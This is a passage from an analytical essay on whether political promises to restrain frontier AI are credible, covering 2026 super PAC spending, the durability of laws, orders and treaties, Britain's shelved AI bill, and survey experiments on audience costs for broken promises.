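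Most of the easily checked promises concern buildings and electricity, not AI systems. Anyone can see whether construction has stopped. But a governor could fully keep a promise to stop data center construction without slowing frontier AI at all, because developers can keep training stronger AI in the data centers they already have and may move their next project to another state.

These promises are also less informative because they are popular. In a Fox News poll that Otterbein and Thompson cite, 70% of voters opposed an AI data center in their own community. Pritzker did act, but with data centers so unpopular, a governor who cared nothing about AI might well have done the same.

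### What a position costs

The clearest consequence of supporting AI limits in 2026 was the risk of attack by a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, as the model for this kind of spending. Fairshake built a large reserve, attacked candidates who wanted strict rules and helped friendly ones in both parties.

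Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, copied this approach in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. A rival network, Public First, appeared months later and says it wants tighter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the network's super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge notes that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

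Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. By late September, AI developers and a few executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The second total includes money from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's sides of the argument and overlaps with the first.

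The networks spent much less than they raised. Together, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and reported $34 million in cash across its network. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

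Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. By his account, the super PACs stayed out of close races because their support had become an embarrassment. They may also have preferred safe seats because backing a certain winner is an inexpensive way to gain allies in Congress. The unspent $34 million can still influence politicians, because a member of Congress considering a vote for an AI pause in 2027 has to wonder where it will be spent.

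Much of this spending is hard for voters to interpret. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, told voters in Utah that they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". Another ad, in Texas, praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Neither message would help a voter guess what the candidate would do about AI. Sledge's analysis also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules, and voters can't learn anything from a donor's support if they don't know who the donor is.

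### The case of Alex Bores

Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025, two months before Leading the Future launched, so Bores couldn't have weighed that group's attacks when he wrote the bill. He could have guessed that similar attacks might come, because Fairshake had shown in 2024 how an industry could campaign against politicians who angered it.

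He then ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, and the Democratic primary became the most expensive AI contest of the year. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, 42% of their spending on primaries. Most of this money was on his side. Public First's Democratic group alone spent over $15 million for him, according to Jewish World Review's *AI reshaping politics*. Another super PAC, with money from the San Francisco billionaire Chris Larsen, ran ads blaming AI for the loss of "millions of jobs" and for data centers that drained water and made noise.

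Bores lost in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly. Lasher was the favorite, had long experience in politics and had $10 million of help from his former boss, the billionaire Michael Bloomberg, so the result doesn't show that the AI industry beat Bores. Nor does it show that voters rejected AI limits. Bores told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

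Hostile spending is some evidence that a candidate is sincere, but it is weaker evidence if the attackers mainly want to scare other candidates. Supporters can also use an attack as advertising. Public First's group cited Leading the Future's involvement as proof that Bores would crack down on corporate power. Once campaigns start doing that, a candidate with no strong views on AI might welcome a few hostile ads.

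Spending to help candidates who support AI limits makes their support a weaker sign of sincerity, because they give up less by taking the position. Suppose that supporting limits raises a candidate's chance of winning by 2 percentage points because some voters like it, but hostile ads lower it by 6. A candidate who doesn't care about AI would lose 4 points and stays quiet. A sincere candidate who would give up 10 points for a chance to limit AI speaks up, so voters can tell the two apart. If friendly ads add 5 points, the candidate who doesn't care gains 1 point overall by supporting limits and speaks up too, so voters can no longer tell who is sincere.

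More generally, let h be the chance of winning lost to hostile ads, f the chance gained from friendly ads, v the gain from voters who like the position, and s what a sincere candidate would sacrifice for the policy. The position separates the two kinds of candidate only if

0 < h − f − v < s.

Everyone takes the position if the net cost h − f − v is negative, and nobody does if it is greater than s. In the 2026 general election, h had probably fallen, because Leading the Future mostly kept out of close races, and v had probably risen as data centers became unpopular. Candidates who publicly supported AI limits that autumn could see the risk from Bores's example, but theirs was probably smaller than his.

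Money from supporters may still help keep a politician honest after the election. If Public First would withdraw its support from a member of Congress who voted against AI limits, or attack that member in the next primary, the member would be penalized for breaking the promise. Political scientists call this tying hands, meaning that the promiser faces a penalty only if the promise is broken. So the $15 million is weak evidence that Bores meant what he said, but it might have made him more likely to do it. This effect depends on Public First watching votes closely and being willing to oppose politicians it has backed.

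Bores's actions after losing are better evidence. By September he had launched the AI organization that commissioned the poll described above. A politician who took up the issue only to win a House seat would have had less reason to continue, although the organization could also help Bores run again.

### What the midterms showed

In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry. In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after focusing her campaign on an immediate moratorium on data-center construction. New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, called for a moratorium and won re-election. Democrats took majorities in both the House and the Senate.

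Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a nonprofit to educate the public about AI's risks, argues that these results were about more than data centers. He thinks voters want a pause on AI development itself, and that Congress should deliver one. He cites polls in which a pause has support across parties and most Americans would even support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. That last finding suggests that some voters would accept the risk of China continuing development.

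The ballot measures can't confirm his view because voters can support limits on data centers for different reasons. Some may fear superintelligence, while others may like AI but not want higher electricity bills or a noisy building next door. Even a landslide wouldn't show how many voters had each reason. Local measures also tend to reach the ballot where residents are already angry about a particular project, so the 41 places may not be typical of the country.

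Plenty of evidence supports the local explanation. A poll in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) found 72% opposed to an AI data center in their community, well above the share who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Americans also became more worried over the year about AI's effects on the environment, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). In the pro-Bores ads, a group trying to elect a champion of AI safety talked about water, noise and jobs, presumably because it expected those complaints to win more votes than a warning about losing control of AI.

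Trahan reads the election as a demand for rules. She cites the same ballot measures, along with exit polls in which voters said AI and data centers were an important influence on their vote for Congress. The exit polls provide better evidence than the ballot measures do that AI affected the congressional vote. But because the finding covers AI and data centers together, it has the same ambiguity and doesn't show whether voters wanted Trahan's safety rules or Krueger's pause. Both writers had also already proposed the policies they say voters wanted.

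Individual candidates' victories are even weaker evidence. Hinojosa and Ayotte both supported a moratorium and won, but a fair test would also count candidates who supported one and lost, and those who opposed one and won. Voters most often named the cost of living as their top concern, and those unhappy with President Trump had other reasons to choose Democrats. In July, Axios had found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The issue of data centers may have helped Hinojosa partly because she could connect it with household bills. If so, her victory is a poor guide to how voters would treat a broken promise on frontier AI.

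Krueger may still be right that most Americans would support a pause, but the evidence for that comes from polls, not from the ballot measures. The election gives politicians reason to fear voters over data centers, but much less reason to expect punishment for letting a frontier AI project continue out of public view.

The new Congress will provide a better test. Representative Yassamin Ansari said days after the election that a pause on advanced AI development should top the Democrats' agenda from the first day. With Democrats controlling both chambers, supporting such a pause would start to carry political risk, because a bill could reach the floor and members would have to vote on it in front of donors as well as voters. Even then, some could vote yes expecting President Trump to veto it.

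## How easily laws, orders and treaties on AI can be undone

If the new Congress passed an AI pause and President Trump vetoed it, two-thirds of both the House and the Senate would have to vote to override him. These hurdles make a pause hard to enact, but they would also protect it afterward, because a later president could not repeal the law alone. A voter or a foreign government can therefore judge a commitment on AI partly by who would have to agree to undo it.

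### Veto players

In political science, a veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. George Tsebelis, who developed the idea in *Veto Players* (2002), argues that policy is harder to change when these players want very different things. Adding players can also make change harder, but only if the new ones want something that the existing ones don't.

Suppose AI policy ranges from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete halt), and the president wants 20, the House 40 and the Senate 70. The president and the House would both like to weaken a law set at 60, but the Senate would refuse. No law between 20 and 70 can change, because any move would take it further from what one of the three wants. A fourth veto player who wanted 50 would make no difference. But if an election produced a Senate that wanted 35, only laws between 20 and 40 would be safe from change, and all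 three could agree to weaken the law at 60.

Changing an executive order requires only the president's agreement. A new president can therefore replace a predecessor's order on inauguration day, however far apart their positions are.

The table ranks the main instruments of American policy, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. Courts can also strike down any that have legal force.

| Instrument | Who must agree to make it | Who can undo it |
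|---|---|---|
| Speech | The speaker | The speaker |
| Political agreement between leaders | Each leader | Any of the leaders, for their own country |
| Executive order | The president | The president or any successor |
| Ratified treaty | The president, two-thirds of the senators voting, and the other country | In practice the president, usually after a notice period |
| Agency rule | The agency, usually after public comment | The agency, usually by the same procedure, or Congress and the president |
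| Decision of an independent body | The body, using powers that Congress gave it | The body, or Congress and the president |
| Statute | The House, the Senate and the president | The same three, or two-thirds of both chambers |

Statutes are even harder to undo than the table suggests. Senate rules require 60 of 100 votes to end debate on most bills, so a minority can block a repeal. Since the 1970s, one party has held the presidency, the House and 60 Senate seats only for some months in 2009 and 2010. However, a simple majority of senators could abolish the 60-vote rule.

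### What a president can undo alone

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to notify the government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was signed. The British think tank Chatham House notes that the order had imposed few binding constraints on developers, so even while in force it would have given Beijing little reason to slow down.

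A finished agency rule would probably have lasted longer. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed one that would have put the reports to the government on a regular schedule, but the department had not completed it when Biden left office. To repeal a rule, an agency usually has to publish its plan, consider public comments and give reasons that can withstand a legal challenge. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration because the administration had not properly explained why it was dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts.

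A government can stop enforcing a rule long before repealing it. In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. That May, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

Statutes can also be undone if a president declines to enforce them. In 2024 Congress passed a law with large majorities from both parties to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then issued a series of orders telling the Justice Department not to enforce it, and TikTok kept operating throughout the year. An AI law would be harder to undo this way if state attorneys general or private citizens could also enforce it in court.

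Another option is to hand decisions to an independent body. Many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates because politicians are tempted to cut them before elections. Similarly, a commission whose members served long fixed terms could license the largest AI training runs, and a president who regretted the policy could not order it to approve one. How well this works depends on whether the members keep their jobs. In 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a statute allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

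### The European Union delays its own law

The European Union's AI Act is a law, and many parties can block changes to it. The European Commission must propose any amendment. The European Parliament and at least 55% of the member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must then approve it. The Act took more than three years to pass and entered into force in August 2024.

Less than two years later, the same institutions amended the EU's AI Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. Companies that supply AI for purposes such as hiring gained 16 months, until December 2027, and those that build it into regulated products such as medical devices gained a year, until August 2028.

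Veto players, whose agreement is needed to change a law, protect it when they disagree, but in the EU they all came to want a delay. Chatham House attributes Europe's retreat from regulation to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worry about holding back growth. These pressures affected governments and legislators across the EU at the same time. News that China had pulled ahead in AI could have the same effect in Washington. The president and both chambers of Congress might then agree within weeks to repeal a pause that none of them could have repealed alone.

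The AI Act included the kind of delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested, but this gave companies two years to lobby against the high-risk duties before any company had to comply.

Still, the EU postponed these duties but did not repeal them. Even the delay required a vote, which a government does not need to drop a campaign promise. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier AI, had already begun to apply in August 2025.

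### State laws and federal override

With Congress stalled, American states have written most of the country's AI law. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used for anything risky.

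A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill without the shutdown and audit requirements. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The full requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

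In this case one veto player, the governor, turned a law that could have restrained developers into one that mainly requires them to disclose information. The same thing has happened elsewhere. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that state lawmakers were replacing broad bills that governors had vetoed or derailed with more targeted ones. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 only after its sponsors accepted changes that brought it closer to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modeled on both (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

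Overlapping state laws are harder to repeal than a single law. A developer that wanted to escape the laws of three states would have to persuade three legislatures and three governors. But Congress could override all three laws with a single federal law, a step called preemption.

The federal government has tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatening some states' federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Levy found that six months later states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway.

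A more serious threat to the state laws comes from members of Congress who want to regulate AI. In June 2026 Trahan and Obernolte, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, released a draft bill that combined federal rules with preemption. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

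Such a bargain would create one national rule, which is simpler to follow than fifty, and would cover developers in states that have no AI law. But it would also concentrate the rules in one place, so if a president stopped enforcing the federal duties a year after the law passed, the states would have to wait two more years before they could step in.

### Treaties and the two-level game

A candidate who promises to reach an agreement with China needs consent in two countries. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described such bargaining as a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the people at home who must approve the result. He called the range of deals that would win approval at home a country's win-set. An agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

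For example, suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many of the largest AI data centers each may run. China would accept up to 150 American centers for every 100 of its own, and the American president would accept as few as 120, so any number from 120 to 150 would satisfy both leaders. But an American treaty also needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. If the 67th most supportive senator insists on at least 140, only a deal between 140 and 150 can succeed. That demand helps the president bargain, much as Schelling's bet helps the house buyer, because the president can truthfully say that 130 would fail in the Senate. But if the senator insists on 160, no deal is possible.

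Leaders sometimes fail to carry out a deal because they misjudged what they could get approved at home. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as opposed to deliberately breaking a deal. Woodrow Wilson helped write the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected it. Chinese officials could believe that an American president was sincere about an AI treaty and still doubt that the Senate would approve it. China has no independent legislature, so its leaders could ratify such a treaty more easily, but fewer people at home could stop them from abandoning it.

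Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which makes support from both parties essential. The Senate approved New START, a 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26 only because 13 Republicans joined the Democrats. Presidents usually avoid this requirement by making executive agreements, which are the great majority of America's international agreements since the Second World War. Some rest on the president's authority alone, while others are approved by ordinary majorities in both chambers of Congress, as a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union limiting nuclear missiles was.

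The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had neither kind of approval. President Obama's administration treated it as a set of political commitments, so the Senate never voted to ratify it. During the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year.

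Ratifying a treaty does not guarantee that a country will stay in it. The Senate approved the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defenses against nuclear missiles, by 88 votes to 2. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal without asking the Senate. Members of Congress sued, but a court dismissed the case. The treaty allowed either party to leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, a president could cite a rival's breakthrough as grounds for leaving.

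The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, about ten times as long as American participation in the Iran deal, but perhaps not because it was a treaty. Obama lacked the votes to make the Iran deal a treaty because most Republicans opposed it, and that opposition also helps explain why a Republican president abandoned it. An AI agreement that both parties supported might survive several presidents in any legal form, while one that barely passed would be at risk after the next election.

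Congress can make it harder for a president to leave a treaty. In December 2023 it passed a law barring a president from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. It could attach the same condition to an AI treaty. No court has tested whether the NATO law is constitutional, but a president who ignored such a law would at least face a legal fight.

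The first international treaty on AI imposes few limits that a government might later want to escape. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it that September, but signing did not make them parties to it. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and it had not met that requirement by the end of 2025.

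The convention exempts much of what a rival would worry about. It does not cover national defense, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a far more powerful model in secret without its government breaking the convention. Any party can also leave with about three months' notice.

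### Britain's move from a law to a compact

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). Labour won a large majority, and few actors can block a British government with a majority, so this looked like the kind of pledge that governments usually keep.

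The King's Speech, which sets out a British government's planned laws, weakened the promise within weeks. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but Slaughter and May's *Is the UK getting an AI bill* points out that the speech did not announce a bill. The expected law would have required companies to give their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing. Early in 2025 ministers put it off until the summer, and Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributes the repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the new Trump administration.

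That June they postponed it for at least another year, this time to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. By December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed there would be no bill, as Influence reported in its *December AI policy update* (2025). The next King's Speech, in May 2026, announced 37 bills. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* found no plans for further AI regulation among them, though one would let companies test new AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

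If Computing's account is right, a foreign government acted as a veto player on Labour's pledge, although Parliament never blocked it. Labour made the promise before Trump's re-election made it harder to keep, so the promise may have been sincere at the time. Ministers could abandon it without a vote because they never introduced a bill. If Parliament had passed the law in 2024, they would have needed a public vote in Parliament to repeal it.

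Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at Cabinet meetings. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The government replied in November, emphasizing the role of existing regulators instead.

Narayan had already said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence because it lacked the infrastructure to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who says Narayan was overstating the law. Owners can sue developers who copy their material without permission, but developers can buy licenses, and copying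 is unlikely to be a crime. British copyright law also does little about training in other countries. When Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

On November 30, 2026, Burnham told a committee of senior members of Parliament that humans must remain in control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives the compact four aims:

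- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister calls these principles "the start of a conversation". The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these standards could make the principles specific enough to check.

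Asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He gave no timetable. His position is weaker than a conditional pledge, because he did not promise to legislate even if the other countries agree to the compact. Waiting for international principles also makes a British law depend on more people. Labour's majority could pass an AI bill alone, but the G20 works by consensus among 19 countries, the EU and the African Union.

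The government has a reasonable argument for waiting, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said in December that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). But Labour's manifesto never promised that, and Parliament could require companies that sell AI in Britain to submit their models for testing, whatever other countries did.

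Even a successful compact would probably be a political agreement that any government could abandon, since the G20 has no power to make binding law. Its members can also issue declarations without the countries that matter most, as they did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when the United States boycotted the summit. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, says that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. According to Chatham House, Washington has little incentive to limit its AI industry by international agreement when it could regulate at home, and Beijing cannot accept outside access to its companies' confidential models.

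Britain's latest budget included another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. This spending is better evidence of concern about AI than the speech is, but much of it protects Britain from attacks and does not commit the government to restrain anyone's AI development.

### The price of a rule that lasts

The obstacles that protect a rule from being undone also make it less likely to be adopted. Suppose a president can certainly sign an order limiting the largest training runs, and there is a 50% chance that the next president will keep it. A statute has a 30% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 90% chance of surviving the next president. Before either exists, the order offers a 50% chance of a lasting limit and the statute only 27%. A candidate's promise to sign an order would therefore be more believable than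 a promise to pass a law, even though a law already in force is more likely to last than an order.

A president can sign the order at once and then ask Congress for a statute. If the order does not affect the statute's chance of passing, the chance of a lasting limit rises to 62%. That is 27% from the statute plus 35% from the cases where the statute fails but the next president keeps the order. In practice, the order might lower the statute's chance of passing because members of Congress feel less urgency, or raise it because they see that the limit is workable.

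Durable rules are also harder to correct. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no special rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT appeared the following year, while legislators were still negotiating the law, so they could add such rules to the draft. If ChatGPT had appeared after the Act passed, they would have had to amend the Act.

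Numerical thresholds become outdated especially fast. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every year, then after three years a developer could use an eighth of the computing to match a model that the law originally covered. A legislature can address this by putting the duty in the statute and letting another body update the number. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change that figure, though the European Parliament or the member governments can object. California's SB 53 is less flexible, because a state department can only recommend new definitions, and the legislature has to pass them before they take effect.

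A regulator that can update a threshold can also raise it until no model qualifies. A legislature could let the regulator lower the threshold alone but require a vote to raise it. That would make the threshold more believable to a rival government, but it would be a mistake if the original threshold turned out to be too low.

Treaty negotiators face a similar choice about the terms for leaving. A treaty with no exit would reassure a rival most, but fewer senators would vote for it, because they could not be sure that the other side would comply or that the technology would develop as they expected. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice to withdraw, a compromise that suited missile defenses because they take years to build. In AI, a country that had prepared in secret might gain a large lead in six months.

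## Whether the public punishes a leader who breaks a promise of restraint

Since a president can usually leave a treaty without asking Congress, fear of losing public support may be the strongest remaining reason to keep an AI agreement. That fear would reassure Beijing only if American voters punish leaders who break promises to other countries, and if Chinese officials believe they do. Political scientists have tested both conditions, but mostly for threats of war. An AI slowdown would depend on promises of restraint, which they have studied much less.

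### How anger at home can persuade a rival

The idea that voters' anger makes leaders more believable abroad comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In Fearon's model of a crisis, each leader can keep escalating, start a war or give way at any point. Giving way brings an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

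Suppose quietly giving up a disputed island is worth 0 to a leader, and fighting a war for it is worth −20. If nobody at home minds an empty threat, the leader can threaten war and then back down without penalty, so the rival can ignore the threat. But if the leader would lose 30 by backing down after a public threat, war becomes the better choice, and the rival has reason to concede. A leader for whom war is worth −50 would still back down, but would lose 30 by doing so, and will therefore probably not make the threat. Public threats thus bind some leaders and discourage others from bluffing. Fearon argued that this gives democracies an advantage, because their voters can remove a leader who backs down.

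The same logic could make a promise of restraint believable. If a president would gain 20 by secretly exceeding an agreed limit on AI training but lose 30 when voters found out, the president would keep to the limit, and China could rely on the promise. If exceeding the limit were worth 50, the president would break the promise and accept the loss.

Moon and Souva argue in *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* that audience costs can help with information problems but not with commitment problems. They found that audience costs made conflict less likely only where commitment problems were not the main concern. An AI slowdown involves both problems. The prospect of voters' anger could help show that a president's promise was sincere, but it might do little to stop the president from breaking that promise once doing so seemed likely to secure a decisive lead.

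### Experiments on empty threats

Audience costs, the public punishment leaders face for backing down, are hard to observe in history because leaders who expect heavy punishment avoid threats they might have to abandon. The cases that would reveal the punishment therefore rarely occur. Michael Tomz got around this problem in 2007 with a survey experiment. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it stayed out. Others read that the president had threatened to send troops if the attack continued, and then did nothing.

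*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that a president who made an empty threat did 16 percentage points worse than one who made no threat, although the invasion continued and America stayed out in both cases. Of those who disapproved, 72% objected to the president "saying one thing and doing another". Tomz also found that the penalty grew when the president had escalated further before backing down, for example with a show of force.

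Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard objected in 2011 that real crises seldom look like this. After studying historical cases, they argued that leaders usually avoid clear threats to keep their options open, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. People who cared about national honor did so whether or not the leader had made an explicit threat.

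These objections suggest that voters rarely face a choice as clear as the one Tomz's respondents faced. They don't show that the respondents were wrong about how they would react. An experimenter can tell people exactly what the president promised and did, whereas a real president can choose vague words and then argue about what they meant. However, the lack of punishment in the historical record is partly what Fearon's theory predicts.

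Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) estimated audience costs from how countries behaved in actual disputes. Besides a country's type of government, a free press and the rules for appointing and removing leaders affected the size of these costs. Both matter for an AI agreement. For example, American journalists could expose a broken promise more easily than Chinese journalists could.

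Another objection is that people in these experiments who disapprove of a president who makes an empty threat may dislike the threat itself, rather than the failure to carry it out. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) argues that the usual comparison makes audience costs too easy to find. It also reports that Americans disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, which they would have little reason to do if they punished empty threats only to protect their own country's reputation.

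Evidence from trade policy concerns promises that are closer to a treaty. In a study reported in a draft of *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) told some people that their leader's trade policy broke an international agreement. People who already supported or opposed free trade hardly reacted. Only those with no opinion on trade policy cared about the broken agreement. So a president who breaks an AI agreement may lose few of the voters who wanted AI to go faster, and may already have lost those who wanted it to slow down.

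### Breaking a promise to hold back

Woodrow Wilson campaigned in 1916 on having kept the United States out of the First World War, then asked Congress to declare war in April 1917. Levy and colleagues point out that most experiments could not have measured how voters would react to such a reversal, because the president in them who promised to stay out always did.

They therefore ran a larger version of Tomz's experiment in the summer of 2014 with 2,226 Americans. Some read that the president had promised to stay out of the conflict and then sent troops anyway. Some of those who read about a broken threat or promise also read that the president had received new information showing that changing course was in America's interest, and that military experts agreed. The table shows how many people approved of the president's handling of the crisis.

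| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |

Levy and colleagues found that a president who sent troops after promising not to was 12 points less popular than one who sent them without having made that promise (41% against 53%). Staying out after threatening to send troops lowered popularity by 22 points, compared with staying out without having made that threat. People therefore punished both kinds of inconsistency, but they punished a broken promise of restraint about half as much as a broken threat.

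For a president who has already promised restraint, the relevant comparison is between keeping the promise and breaking it. Approval was 51% when the president kept it and 41% when the president broke it, a difference of 10 points. When the president cited new information as the reason for breaking it, approval was also 51%, which removed the political reason to keep it. This comparison combines people's views on inconsistency with their views on sending troops, but a president deciding what to do would have to consider both.

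Levy and colleagues suggest why people were more forgiving when a president broke a promise of restraint. Even when the survey mentioned no new information, people were 8 points more likely to assume that the president had received some if he had broken a promise to stay out. The threat was also explicitly conditional on a continued attack, while many people may have understood the promise to stay out as applying only for the time being.

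People thought breaking a promise of restraint damaged America's credibility, but they didn't blame the president much for it. A broken promise and an empty threat each made them over 30 percentage points more likely to say that other countries would doubt America's future threats and promises. The broken promise made them only 8 points more likely to call the president incompetent, compared with over 30 points for the empty threat.

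The participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and the study measured approval of how a president handled an invented crisis, not votes. Other evidence on broken promises of restraint is mixed. Quek's *Type II Audience Costs* (2017) also found that people punished a leader who entered a conflict after promising not to fight. According to Quek, such a leader loses approval both for being inconsistent and for no longer seeming peaceful.

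But when Takei and Paolino repeated Levy and colleagues' experiment in the summer of 2021, Americans still punished empty threats but were no less supportive of a president who went to war after promising to stay out than of one who had been consistent (*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, 2022). They suggest that the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out may depend on the period or the context. The original effect was fairly small, and a simple excuse removed most of it, so a government would be unwise to rely on it for its security.

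Formal commitments may be harder to escape than informal ones. In *Reneging on Alliances* (2023), Quek, Souva and Xu tested ways for a leader to get out of defending an ally. Several excuses that reduce the public penalty for an empty threat did not reduce it for a broken alliance, but people were more forgiving when keeping the commitment would have been costly. By analogy, a president might find it harder to explain away breaking a signed AI agreement than dropping a line from a speech. The exception, and the one that would worry China most, is when the agreement seemed to be losing America its lead.

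### Reputation in other countries

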